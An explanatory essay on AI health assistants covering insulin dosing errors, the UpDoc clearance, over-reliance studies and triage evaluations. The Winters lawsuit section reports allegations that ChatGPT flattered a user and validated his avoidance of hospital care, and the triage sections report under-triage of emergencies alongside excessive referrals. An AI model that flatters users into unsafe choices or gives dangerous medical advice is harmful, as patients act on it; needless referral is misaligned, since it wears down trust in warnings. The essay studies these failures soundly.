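An assistant can also do harm by leaving treatment as it is, for example if its safety check blocks too many dose increases. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) report in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* that nearly a quarter of US adults with type 2 diabetes have an HbA1c above 8%. They blame this partly on clinics that adjust insulin only at visits every three to six months, and on clinicians who don't raise the dose when they should. Going from 24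 units to 40 in steps of 2 takes eight changes, which is 24 days at one change every three days but two years at one every three months, though most doctors would take bigger steps.

### Forty-two units instead of 24

In an example rule for basal insulin from the 2026 standards, the patient raises the dose by 2 units every three days until her fasting glucose reaches the target, as long as it doesn't go too low. If her glucose does go too low, she and her doctor look for the cause, and they cut the dose by 10% to 20% if they find no clear reason. Marrison, Bragg and Tran (2026), in *Type 2 Diabetes*, likewise allow a change as often as every two to three days.

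While fasting glucose is above target, the calculation is:

next dose = current dose + 2

With a fasting glucose of 170, our patient's next dose should be 24 + 2 = 26 units. With the wrong entry, it is 42 + 2 = 44 units, which is 83% more than the 24 units she took last night. The rule limits risk by changing the dose in small steps, but this only works if the starting dose is right. If nobody corrects the entry and her readings stay high, the next two instructions will be 46 and 48 units instead of 28 and 30, so the error will stay at 18 units.

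Four common checks differ in whether they would stop the 44 units:

| Check | Does it stop the 44 units? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what she injected last night | Yes, if she answers 24 and the software compares this with the stored 42 | The screen already shows 42 and she taps "yes" |
| Limit each change to 4 units | Only if the software measures the change from the dose she took (20 units) | Measured from the stored dose, the change is 2 units |
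| Set a maximum dose | Only if the maximum is below 44 | Her doctor has left room for later increases |
| Stop increases after low glucose | No, it works only after the harm has begun | The low happens at night and nobody records it |

The maximum is hard to choose. An American Diabetes Association (2024) infographic based on its 2024 standards lists a basal dose above 0.5 units per kilogram of body weight as a sign that a patient may be on too much. A maximum set at that threshold would be 40 units if our patient weighs 80 kg, which would block the mistaken 44-unit dose, but 45 units if she weighs 90 kg, which would let it through. *Evolution of Guideline Recommendations on Insulin Therapy in Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* reports that the association raised the threshold to between 0.7 and 1.0 in 2019 and returned to 0.5 a year later. The 2026 chart that Novo Nordisk reproduces lists warning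 signs such as low glucose and a large drop overnight, but gives no numerical threshold. A doctor therefore has to pick a maximum for each patient, and one high enough for a patient who may need more insulin next year will let some errors through.

Cutting the dose after a low doesn't undo the error either. A 20% cut takes our patient from 44 units to about 35, and a 10% cut to about 40. She would need three cuts of 20%, or six of 10%, to get back to 24 or below. *Practical guidance on the initiation, titration, and switching of basal insulins* suggests cutting the dose by 2 to 4 units or 10%, which could leave her on 42, the number that caused the problem. A table from 2015 American guidelines, reprinted in *RSSDI clinical practice recommendations for the management of type 2 diabetes mellitus*, recommends a cut of 20% to 40% when glucose falls below 40 mg/dL. Even a 40% cut would leave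 her on about 26 units, after a dangerous night. Looking for the cause of the low, as the 2026 standards advise, is more useful here than any percentage cut, provided someone checks the stored dose as well as what she ate.

Asking about last night's dose is the best of the four checks because it uses information from outside the record before she injects. The software has to ask for the number, since she might be tired and just say yes to "Still 42 units?" If she mistypes 24 as 42 in her answer, the software can compare it with her earlier answers and query the jump. A pen that records each basal injection would avoid the typing. But many connected systems record only mealtime insulin, and *Insulin pens and the digital ecosystem* warns that when users have to enter the long-acting dose themselves, the entry may be missing or differ from the dose they took.

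The opposite error is less dramatic. If a man takes 42 units and the assistant stores 24, it will next tell him to take 26 units, which is 38% below his real dose. His glucose will rise over the following days, giving him time to notice the change on his meter. But if the assistant then raises the dose by 2 units every three days, he will need 24 days to get back to 42.

### A language model that chooses and one that only converses

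A language model could calculate tonight's dose itself, or ordinary code could calculate it using a fixed dosing rule, which always gives the same output for the same inputs. With a fixed rule, the model asks the patient for her numbers, passes them to the code and puts the result into words.

Fixed rules are much easier to test than a language model. Whole-unit doses from 1 to 100 and fasting readings from 40 to 400 mg/dL give 36,100 combinations, and a developer can run all of them in seconds and repeat the test after every update. Nobody can test a language model this exhaustively, because patients can describe the same night in countless ways and the wording can change the answer. Chao and colleagues found this effect with questions that assumed an outdated fact.

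The best argument for letting the model choose is that it can consider information for which a rule has no field. If our patient writes that she has a stomach bug and has barely eaten for two days, a rule that reads only her last three fasting glucose values may still raise her insulin. A good doctor wouldn't, and a strong language model probably wouldn't either. But the model can help without controlling the dose. A developer could allow it to hold back an increase and alert the clinic, but never to increase the dose itself. A mistake by the model would then usually lead to a few days of high glucose rather than a dangerous low.

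Software that adapts to each user doesn't necessarily give better doses. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a crossover trial that analyzed 33 people with type 1 diabetes, in which an adaptive mealtime insulin calculator did no better than a non-adaptive one. Users accepted 78.7% of the adaptive calculator's recommendations, compared with 93.5% of the other's. The adaptive calculator was not a language model, so the result is only a reason to keep expectations modest.

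Innolitics, a medical-device consultancy, argues in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that when code does the arithmetic, the main risk is that the model extracts the wrong facts or sends them to the wrong place. Suppose our patient says, "I took 24. No, wait, that was Tuesday, I skipped last night." The code needs a zero for last night. If the model passes on 24, even a perfectly tested rule will calculate from a dose she skipped. In Pugh and colleagues' test of Verily's system, most of the avoidable losses also occurred during extraction.

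### The Stanford voice-assistant trial

The best direct evidence for combining conversation with a fixed rule comes from a trial by Nayak and colleagues at four Stanford primary care clinics in 2021 and 2022. They enrolled 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust a once-daily basal insulin. The participants' average HbA1c was 9.6%. Half, chosen at random, got an Amazon smart speaker with the researchers' software. The others got usual care, an online log, and a speaker that only reminded them to fill it in.

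Before the software started, each patient's clinician chose a starting dose, a target range for fasting glucose and instructions for changing the dose. Patients then reported their insulin and fasting glucose in a daily voice check-in of about two minutes, and the software calculated the next dose with rules that followed American endocrinology guidelines. It had protocols for low and high glucose and changed the dose only when the reports met strict conditions on both glucose and missed injections. Clinicians could see the data in real time.

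After eight weeks, the results were:

| | Voice assistant (16 people) | Usual care (16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Reached their fasting glucose target | 13 (81%) | 4 (25%) |
| Average change in fasting glucose | Down 45.9 mg/dL | Up 23.0 mg/dL |
| Insulin taken as directed, from patients' logs | 82.9% | 50.2% |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
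| Episodes of non-severe low glucose | 11 | 10 |

The number of dose changes probably explains most of the benefit. Both groups saw a diabetes clinician 1.3 times on average, but people in usual care had almost no other chance to change their dose. Clinicians still changed the plan for four of the 16 patients in the voice group, three times to alter settings such as the target or the maximum dose and once to raise the dose.

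The size of the benefit is less certain. Glucose in the usual-care group got worse, so the difference between groups may be larger than it would be elsewhere. Some people in that group may also have had insulin doses or lows that they didn't log, so the figures of 11 and 10 aren't quite comparable. Nobody had a severe low, but with only 16 people using the assistant, that result is compatible with a true risk of up to about 17% over eight weeks. Larger studies of people who adjust their own insulin give stronger evidence that patients can safely follow such rules. One example is the Italian trial reported in *Comparable efficacy with similarly low risk of hypoglycaemia* (Bonadonna, Giaccari and colleagues, 2020).

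The trial also left out much of what makes a record-keeping assistant risky. Its software predated today's language models and held short, scripted conversations through Alexa. It started from a dose that a clinician had just entered, rather than a three-year-old medicine list or a half-remembered remark about someone's father.

### UpDoc's design

Innolitics traces the prescription software UpDoc back to this trial. UpDoc is for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists its parts: a clinician web portal, a patient app, and a cloud application containing a Conversation Service (the "UpDoc Agent") and a Clinical Service. Patients can report glucose, meals, symptoms and missed doses by voice, text or manual entry, and a meter or sensor can send readings directly. The cloud application calculates the insulin instruction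 from the clinician's settings.

For our patient, a doctor would first choose glargine, a starting dose of 24 units, a maximum dose, a glucose target and a rule for changing the dose. The doctor would also decide what the app should tell her to do about low or high glucose that isn't an emergency. If the doctor had chosen the 2-unit rule and she reported 170 one morning, the conversational part would collect the number, the calculation would give 26 units, and the app would tell her the new dose.

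Most of the checks in the insulin example appear in some form in the company's own summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter. UpDoc limits how much one instruction can differ from the last. It tells patients to enter the dose they took if it differs from the recommended one, so they and their clinicians can review the change. It doesn't try to diagnose symptoms. If a patient reports a symptom the plan covers, UpDoc may change the dose or lock itself and tell her to get medical help, but it always locks if the plan doesn't cover the symptom.

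The calculation starts from the current insulin instruction, as in the simple rule above. If the doctor copies 42 units from a wrong medicine list when setting up the plan, a limit on the size of each dose change won't catch the error. A log of the doses the patient actually took will show the mismatch, but a doctor might not read it for weeks, so a mismatch that large should stop the calculation at once.

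Public documents contain little information about the conversational part. In June 2026 the company announced clearance for what it calls the first medical-device software with patient-facing language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Digital Health Insights reports that the model doesn't decide whether to change an insulin dose. But Innolitics points out that the FDA's public record doesn't identify the model, its version or its instructions, or describe how the company tests them together. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often UpDoc misinterprets a number a patient says, such as taking 24 as 42.

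### What the FDA's clearance rests on

UpDoc reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The FDA received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared it on 23 December. The predicate was d-Nav, Hygieia's insulin calculator, which the FDA cleared in February 2019. Both are prescription products that calculate the next dose for people with type 2 diabetes from a plan that a clinician sets up. UpDoc added voice, chat and the symptom locks. Both products also have a stop for low glucose. When a reading is low, d-Nav makes no recommendation and the user follows the clinician's guidance, according to ADCES's *d-Nav by Hygieia*.

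The decision summary lists "Clinical Studies" as "Not applicable". The FDA did not rely on a trial in which patients used UpDoc and researchers counted their episodes of low blood sugar. In *Hygieia's cloud-based insulin titration app wins 510(k) clearance*, Muoio reported on a randomised trial of d-Nav with 181 patients, but that service combined the software with a small team of health professionals. Its results can't show how patients fare with a different dosing plan and a conversational agent that collects the numbers.

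The company did submit usability studies, which test whether the intended users can operate a product without dangerous mistakes. The participants were clinicians who set up treatment plans and adults with type 2 diabetes whose experience with technology and with managing their illness varied. The FDA concluded that they could perform all the critical tasks safely, but its summary doesn't report how many people took part or how many mistakes they made. The agency also reviewed the software's design, risk analysis and tests at the level it uses for products whose failure could seriously hurt someone. The studies and the review are evidence that the code works and that people can use the screens. But a usability test lasts only hours, and patients may answer less carefully after hundreds of check-ins.

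The clearance includes a predetermined change control plan, a list of future changes that the regulator approves in advance, with the tests each must pass. The company can make these changes without a new application. The summary announces six categories and lists five:

- new default values, including the fasting glucose target, the number of readings in an average and the highest dose a clinician can set
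- new insulin products and updated dose ranges
- new dosing features, such as carbohydrate counting and sliding scales
- new languages and changes to the screens
- new ways to bring in data, such as Apple's health data store

Every automated test must pass, and a fixed rule must still calculate the dose. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, with no unit conversion errors. If our patient's meter shows 130 and the reading arrives through Apple's store, UpDoc must receive 130. This strict and sensible standard would catch software that read 7.2 mmol/L as 7.2 mg/dL. However, it checks only the transfer, so it would not catch a reading that her father took with her meter.

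Raising the highest dose that clinicians can set needs more care, because it loosens one of the few checks that can stop a wrong dose before anyone injects it. Some patients need large doses, and the plan requires experts to review changes for clinical safety. Still, it would be safer to keep each existing patient's maximum unchanged until their own doctor raises it.

### What a fixed rule cannot repair

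A fixed rule gives the right answer only for the inputs it receives. A rule whose only input is our patient's fasting glucose of 170 raises her dose even if she ran out of insulin last week, and when she gets her new supply she will inject more than she needs. The Stanford software's condition on missed injections guards against this, as long as patients report them.

Other facts never reach the rule. When her eGFR falls from 52 to 28, insulin stays in her body longer, but patients don't report kidney results to UpDoc. Unless her doctor sees the result and changes the plan, the software can adjust the dose only after her glucose starts to drop. The rule also has no information about the bedtime snack she eats for fear of a low. The snack raises her morning glucose, so the rule increases her insulin, which gives her a better reason to eat a bigger snack. A record-keeping assistant that has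 a record of the snack could detect this loop and tell her doctor. This is a good argument for connecting the two kinds of software, using the stored records to raise questions and warnings while the rule sets the dose.

A fixed rule is reliable but narrow in scope. UpDoc covers only insulin in type 2 diabetes, and only after a clinician has prescribed it and set it up. It gives our patient no guidance on whether to take ibuprofen or what to do about lisinopril. Nayak and colleagues suggest that similar software could manage hypertension, and a rule for home blood pressure readings is fairly easy to write. But changing lisinopril also calls for blood tests, so the software would need to wait for the results and have instructions for what to do if none came.

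A narrow product also has to stop more often. If on a Saturday night she reports a new symptom that her plan doesn't cover, UpDoc locks and tells her to seek medical attention. That is probably the right response for the software, but it leaves her without a dose. She may well ask a general assistant on the same phone instead, which has her whole history and doesn't lock.

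## Over-reliance by patients and clinicians

Our patient still has to decide whether to act on what the general assistant tells her that Saturday night. Over-reliance means acting on advice more than its reliability in that case warrants, and under-reliance means acting on it less than that reliability warrants. If a mistyped entry leads the assistant to tell her to inject 44 units and she does, she over-relies on it. If she takes ibuprofen despite its correct warning, she under-relies on it.

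Trust is a belief about the assistant, while reliance is what a person does. A patient may follow an assistant she distrusts because nobody else is awake, or trust it and still call the clinic before changing her insulin. High trust isn't necessarily a mistake, but an assistant's accuracy can vary by topic. For example, an assistant might get 95 of 100 answers right, with all five errors among its ten answers about doses. A patient who follows every answer would get good advice on diet and exercise but badly over-rely on the assistant for doses, where half its answers are wrong.

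Automation bias is a common cause of over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes it as a tendency to follow a machine's recommendation and discount evidence against it. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, it leads to errors of commission and omission. Our patient would make an error of commission if she injected 44 units on the assistant's advice while her pen still showed last night's 24, and an error of omission if she went two years without a kidney test because the assistant never suggested one. Errors of omission are harder to notice because there is no wrong recommendation to question.

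### Why a remembered history may increase reliance

Advice that cites stored facts sounds personal. If the assistant tells a patient she can stay on metformin because her eGFR is 52, she may feel that someone has read her chart and thought about her case. But she can tell from the number only that the software retrieved an entry. If her eGFR has since fallen to 28, general advice to check her latest result would be safer, although it would sound less expert.

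After a run of good answers, a patient has less reason to check the next one. Checking less is sensible when the next question is similar, but six months of good dinner ideas are weak evidence that the assistant will get an insulin dose right. The record entries it uses to suggest the dose may also be out of date by then.

*Augmentation or erosion* reports an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that suggests how much clinicians' checking of AI advice can decline. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Everyone saw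 the ten correct suggestions first, so the study can't separate their effect from the effect of wrong advice in general.

Advice based on stored records can be hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A patient can't easily verify an answer without seeing which record entries it was based on, and ChatGPT's list of sources may omit some of those entries.

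Memory could also reduce over-reliance. A patient who notices that the assistant has wrongly listed her lisinopril as stopped may check its answers more carefully afterwards. Advice that takes her kidney function into account may also deserve more reliance than advice that doesn't. The effect of memory on reliance is inferred from studies of other systems and could differ between patients.

### The Winters lawsuit

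In July 2026, Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court, alleging a pattern similar to the one above. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers wrote, gives his side.

Winters began using ChatGPT with the GPT-4o model in June 2024. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, it told him to consult a healthcare provider. He later uploaded X-rays and laboratory results. The complaint alleges that such disclaimers became rarer as he used ChatGPT more, and then disappeared.

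In June 2025, a man had spells of dizziness and unstable blood pressure. ChatGPT allegedly told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to rest in a recliner. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, it allegedly called his choice "physiologically sound". On 13 July, he had a massive pulmonary embolism (blood clots in the lungs), which his doctors attributed to lack of movement.

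The complaint also describes ChatGPT's background memory, which OpenAI introduced in April 2025. The two memories it quotes concern his faith and his feeling that he wasn't doing enough, and the replies allegedly took on the language of a sermon. So memory's alleged role was to make the advice more persuasive, not to supply a wrong medical fact.

OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that newer versions are better at recognising when someone needs medical attention, according to Quartz (2026). Winters wants damages and a suspension of ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators review its safety. He used the ordinary chatbot, before ChatGPT Health existed.

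These are allegations, and some facts in the complaint make the cause harder to establish. Doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms for years before he turned to ChatGPT, and the emergency crew that examined him on 8 June said he appeared stable. But his hospital doctors thought that smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. If so, doctors might have found them during a hospital visit in June.

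In a separate case, a college student's family sued OpenAI in May over his overdose, alleging that he followed ChatGPT's advice on mixing substances (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026).

### Patients who use chatbots to decide on care

Experiments give a better idea than lawsuits of how people usually respond to chatbot advice, because lawsuits come from the worst cases. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search. Participants read medical scenarios, then had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

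When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. For people using the same models, both figures were lower, at less than 34.5% and less than 44.2%. These people were no better than the control group at choosing the right action and were worse at naming a relevant condition.

Part of the problem was missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out details the model needed. A record-keeping assistant could supply some of these, such as the patient's medicines, but not a symptom that began an hour ago.

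The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but participants left about half of these out of their final answers. This looks like under-reliance, but participants also kept many wrong suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the chatbots mentioned were correct, compared with 39% of those the participants listed, so participants could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. One participant explained a choice by saying the AI had seemed confident.

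Explanations can make over-reliance on AI worse. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions with help from an AI. When a language model explained the AI's diagnosis, lay people's accuracy rose by about 13% if the diagnosis was right and fell by about 21% if it was wrong. These figures come from *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, in which Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, describes the published study.

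If both figures are percentage points, such advice improves average accuracy once the AI is right more than 62% of the time (21 ÷ 34). Most health assistants probably exceed that on common questions. But average accuracy counts all errors equally, and for our patient one wrong insulin dose could outweigh many good answers about diet.

### Does ChatGPT Health recognise emergencies?

Over-reliance is especially dangerous when an assistant tells someone who needs urgent care to wait. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health for this error in January 2026, days after its launch. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the study the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health.

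The researchers wrote 60 versions of 30 scenarios and varied details such as race and sex to get 960 answers. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four urgency levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. ChatGPT Health chose too low a level in 52% of emergencies, which is the paper's best-known result.

That figure represents 33 of 64 answers, from only two scenarios. Of the 33 errors, 28 involved a worsening asthma attack and five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. In another 128 answers, about stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reactions and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health sent every patient to the emergency department.

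The borderline cases, which are more relevant to our patient, included a person with kidney disease and high potassium, and another with severe high blood pressure and a headache. When either of the two most urgent levels was acceptable, the AI chose one of them in 99.5% of 384 answers. It also told 65% of people who could safely stay at home to see a doctor.

Adding test results and vital signs cut unnecessary referrals from 95% to 34% among people who could stay at home. But all five ketoacidosis errors occurred when the message included laboratory results. In some of them, ChatGPT Health recognised probable ketoacidosis but then cited normal potassium or kidney results as reassuring. An assistant with a full record might therefore make fewer unnecessary referrals but still wrongly treat a normal result as reassuring.

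When the researchers added an anchoring statement, meant to push the answer one way, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of borderline answers, compared with 3.3% without it. A reassuring remark in conversation memory might have the same effect for months, though the study didn't test this. The researchers started a new conversation each time and told the system to use only the information in the message, so stored records didn't affect the answers.

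Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, repeated the test on six other models. They kept the medical facts the same but changed the wording of the message and the form of the answer. For the four emergency cases, the numbers of answers that sent the patient to the emergency department at once were:

| Case | Original exam format | Patient-style message, free answer | Patient-style message, one-letter answer |
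|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with laboratory results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma with measurements | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

Where a cell has two numbers, the two AI judges gave the free-text answers different scores. Overall, the models gave too low a level in 17% of answers in the exam format, 50% in free text and 21% with one letter. But all the free-text answers counted as errors advised same-day care. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now and go to the emergency department if they were high. The physician who audited a sample of answers rated the two from these cases appropriate and safe.

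The 52% figure isn't a good estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in an emergency, because most of those failures come from one asthma case on which doctors may reasonably disagree. The ketoacidosis errors are harder to excuse, because those patients had laboratory results that required emergency treatment, and a person who took "within 24 to 48 hours" literally could have waited a day. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and neither study included a second message from the patient, such as "my glucose is 320", which could have changed the advice.

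### When doctors receive wrong advice

Medical training helps people reject wrong advice, but not always. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

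The physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half the cases contained errors, so the drop in those cases was probably about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger still.

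In Xu and colleagues' skin study, physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, but medical students deferred to it more than experienced doctors did. Xu's explanation is that experts can compare the AI's reasoning with what they already know, while beginners may treat that reasoning as part of the evidence. Even the physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

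*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also offers some reassuring evidence from real clinics. It describes a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot for use before a specialist appointment. If doctors had simply copied PreA's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors without it. A classifier could barely tell the two groups' notes apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment. However, the trial compared ordinary use of the chatbot with no chatbot, so it can't show what the doctors would have done with a seriously wrong assessment.

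None of the experiments with planted or known AI errors gave the AI a patient's stored history. A mammogram or written case contains most of the evidence a doctor needs to find the AI's mistake, but an answer based on three years of records may leave out much of that evidence.

### Does a clinician's review make an assistant safe?

Companies and regulators often point to a clinician as the safeguard against wrong advice. This works only if the clinician sees the advice before the patient acts on it, has time to review it, has information that doesn't come from the assistant, and is willing to overrule it.

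Clinicians often don't see the advice AI assistants give patients. A doctor sees a conversation in Health in ChatGPT only if the patient shares it, while One Medical's clinicians can view conversations with Amazon's assistant. *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026) reports that licensed providers review the health records of people who use Verily Me, a consumer service from Verily, and make personal recommendations, but even this isn't the same as checking each answer before the user reads it. According to the Winters complaint, his hospital doctors did not learn that he had used ChatGPT until after the embolism.

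Clinicians could not review every conversation. Ant Group's Afu handles nearly 20 million health consultations a day. Reviewing each one for two minutes would take about 83,000 clinicians working eight-hour days. Software would have to choose which conversations a human should review, and the severity ratings in Verily's two-stream test were too unreliable for that. More time doesn't guarantee a good review. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, more than many doctors could spare for a patient's chat.

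Independent information is probably the hardest condition to meet. Suppose our patient's doctor reads a summary from the assistant that leaves out lisinopril. If a nurse has already copied the error from the July list into the chart, the chart will seem to confirm the summary, and the doctor may accept the error even without automation bias.

Suppose a doctor with independent information would catch 80 of 100 wrong answers. If 50 of the 100 come from a false entry that the doctor also reads, and the doctor catches only five of those, the total falls to 45 (40 of the other 50, plus these five). The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why two checks based on the same record provide much less protection than two separate checks. A pharmacy record, a new blood test or a direct question to the patient would give the doctor some independent information, so the record needs to be reconciled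 with such sources before the doctor reads a finished summary.

The evidence on doctors' willingness to overrule AI is mixed. The trial in Pakistan and the mammogram study found that they were not willing enough. But Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on algorithm aversion find that people reject algorithmic advice even when told it is more accurate, and that this tendency is strongest among experts. Doctors are evidently willing to overrule a machine but have more trouble knowing when they should.

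A clinician's review can reduce errors, but it isn't enough to make an assistant safe. Review is most useful when the clinician has independent evidence and checks a few important decisions, such as the maximum dose in an insulin plan.

### The cost of waiting for a clinician

There is a good case for letting patients act on some advice without waiting for a clinician. Nayak and colleagues describe clinics that adjust insulin only every three to six months, so a question that comes up at a random time would wait six weeks to three months on average. Athni notes that consumer assistants could also expand access for people in rural areas, though this benefit is unmeasured.

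In the Stanford trial, far more people reached their glucose target with the voice assistant than with usual care, which is evidence that following good instructions between visits can help a great deal. But those instructions came from a fixed dosing rule, so the result doesn't show that patients should follow a general chatbot the same way.

Ignoring good advice also leads to worse decisions. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some doctors access to a language model while others used only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 doctors in the trial, those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, but the model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group. If the doctors had made better use of its answers, they could have gained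 much more than two points. Some of the gap may come from how they phrased their questions rather than from rejecting correct answers, and written cases suit a model better than a consultation does.

If our patient has learned to ignore the assistant because it sends her to a doctor for every minor complaint, she may also ignore a correct warning about ibuprofen. Requiring her to ask her doctor about everything would prevent some harm, but it would also leave her with high blood sugar for longer.

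How an assistant's advice is checked should depend on the harm it could cause. A patient can act on dinner ideas without any review. To change her insulin, she needs either a fixed rule that her doctor has set up or the doctor's approval. If she has symptoms such as chest pain or confusion, the assistant should send her to emergency care at once, because waiting for a review would be more dangerous than an unnecessary trip.

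### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Xie and colleagues propose that AI-generated health summaries should identify their data sources, their dates and any uncertainty. They say the framework still needs testing, so it doesn't establish how many errors such labels would prevent. Still, showing that an answer used "eGFR 52, clinic blood test, 14 months ago" gives our patient something specific to question. That should help if people defer more to advice that is hard to check.

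Explaining the assistant's reasoning is less promising. In the skin study, fluent explanations made wrong advice more harmful to lay people. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an older study in which clinicians shown systematically biased AI predictions scored 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. A source label can also mislead if the clinic's entry came from the assistant's own July list.

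The evidence for asking for confirmation before consequential advice is also only indirect. People defer more when they see the AI's answer first, which is a reason to ask our patient to enter last night's dose herself rather than confirm the stored one. The assistant should save such questions for decisions that could hurt her, since she will probably stop reading them if they appear with every recipe. OpenAI found that most Health users chose to skip its permission prompts. Those prompts concerned data access rather than doses, but the finding suggests that people quickly tire of being asked.

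A chatbot's confidence ratings are useful only if they are lower when its answers are more likely to be wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that 95.6% of the chatbots' 1,665 confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies they missed. If the ratings were unrelated to accuracy, about 22 of those 23 would still be high. A patient would have learned almost nothing from the ratings about which answers to doubt.

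An assistant that keeps health records can base its warnings on gaps and conflicts in those records, which are a better guide to uncertainty than the model's confidence estimate. Ordinary code can detect that a kidney result is 14 months old, or that the clinic and the patient disagree about lisinopril. The warning can then be specific: "Your last kidney test is over a year old, so I can't tell you whether metformin is still safe." Patients may not heed this warning, but they can learn from it that they need a new test, which they couldn't learn from a label such as "medium confidence".

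Sharing the conversation with the doctor makes review possible, but the evidence doesn't yet show that it makes patients safer. In the PreA trial, the chatbot had no detectable effect on doctors' decisions. This is reassuring about automation bias, but it doesn't show that the chatbot helped doctors catch mistakes. A full transcript could also take longer to read than the appointment lasts. Xu suggests that patients should arrive with what they noticed, what they learned, what remains uncertain and what they want to ask. Our patient could usefully include this line: "The assistant lists lisinopril as stopped, based on a chat in May, but the clinic lists it as active." Her doctor could settle that by asking whether she took a tablet that morning.

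## Clinical validation: what would show that an assistant is safe over time

To show that an assistant is safe for thousands of patients over several years, its developer needs evidence from trials. Published studies measure three things: how often a model answers test questions correctly when researchers give it the facts, how safely the assistant works in use, and whether patients' health improves. Safety in use depends on what patients type, which entries the software retrieves and what people do with the answer. Better health means lower HbA1c and blood pressure without more falls, kidney injuries or episodes of severe hypoglycaemia.

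An assistant can do well on one of these and badly on another. It might answer every test question about metformin correctly but still rely on our patient's outdated eGFR of 52. An assistant that sent her to the doctor for every question might be safe without improving her health.

### From correct answers to better health

A high test score is a reason to expect better health only if four things are true. The test must resemble real patients' questions and records, and the assistant must receive the same facts in use as in the test. People must act on its good advice and reject its bad advice, and acting on the good advice must improve their health.

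Whether a test resembles real use depends partly on what counts as a pass. *ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 126 data-analysis tasks based on patients' records over time. The best agent produced working code for 86.4% of the tasks and the right final answer for 54.0%, but its strict pass rate was only 29.4%, and a developer could truthfully quote any of these figures. Other tests measure only the quality of the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's written explanations of glucose-sensor data with clinicians', using raters who didn't know who wrote which. This tests the explanations fairly but can't show whether anyone's glucose changed.

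The next two conditions already look doubtful. In the memory benchmarks, systems often missed or misused stored entries, and participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment could barely tell good advice from bad.

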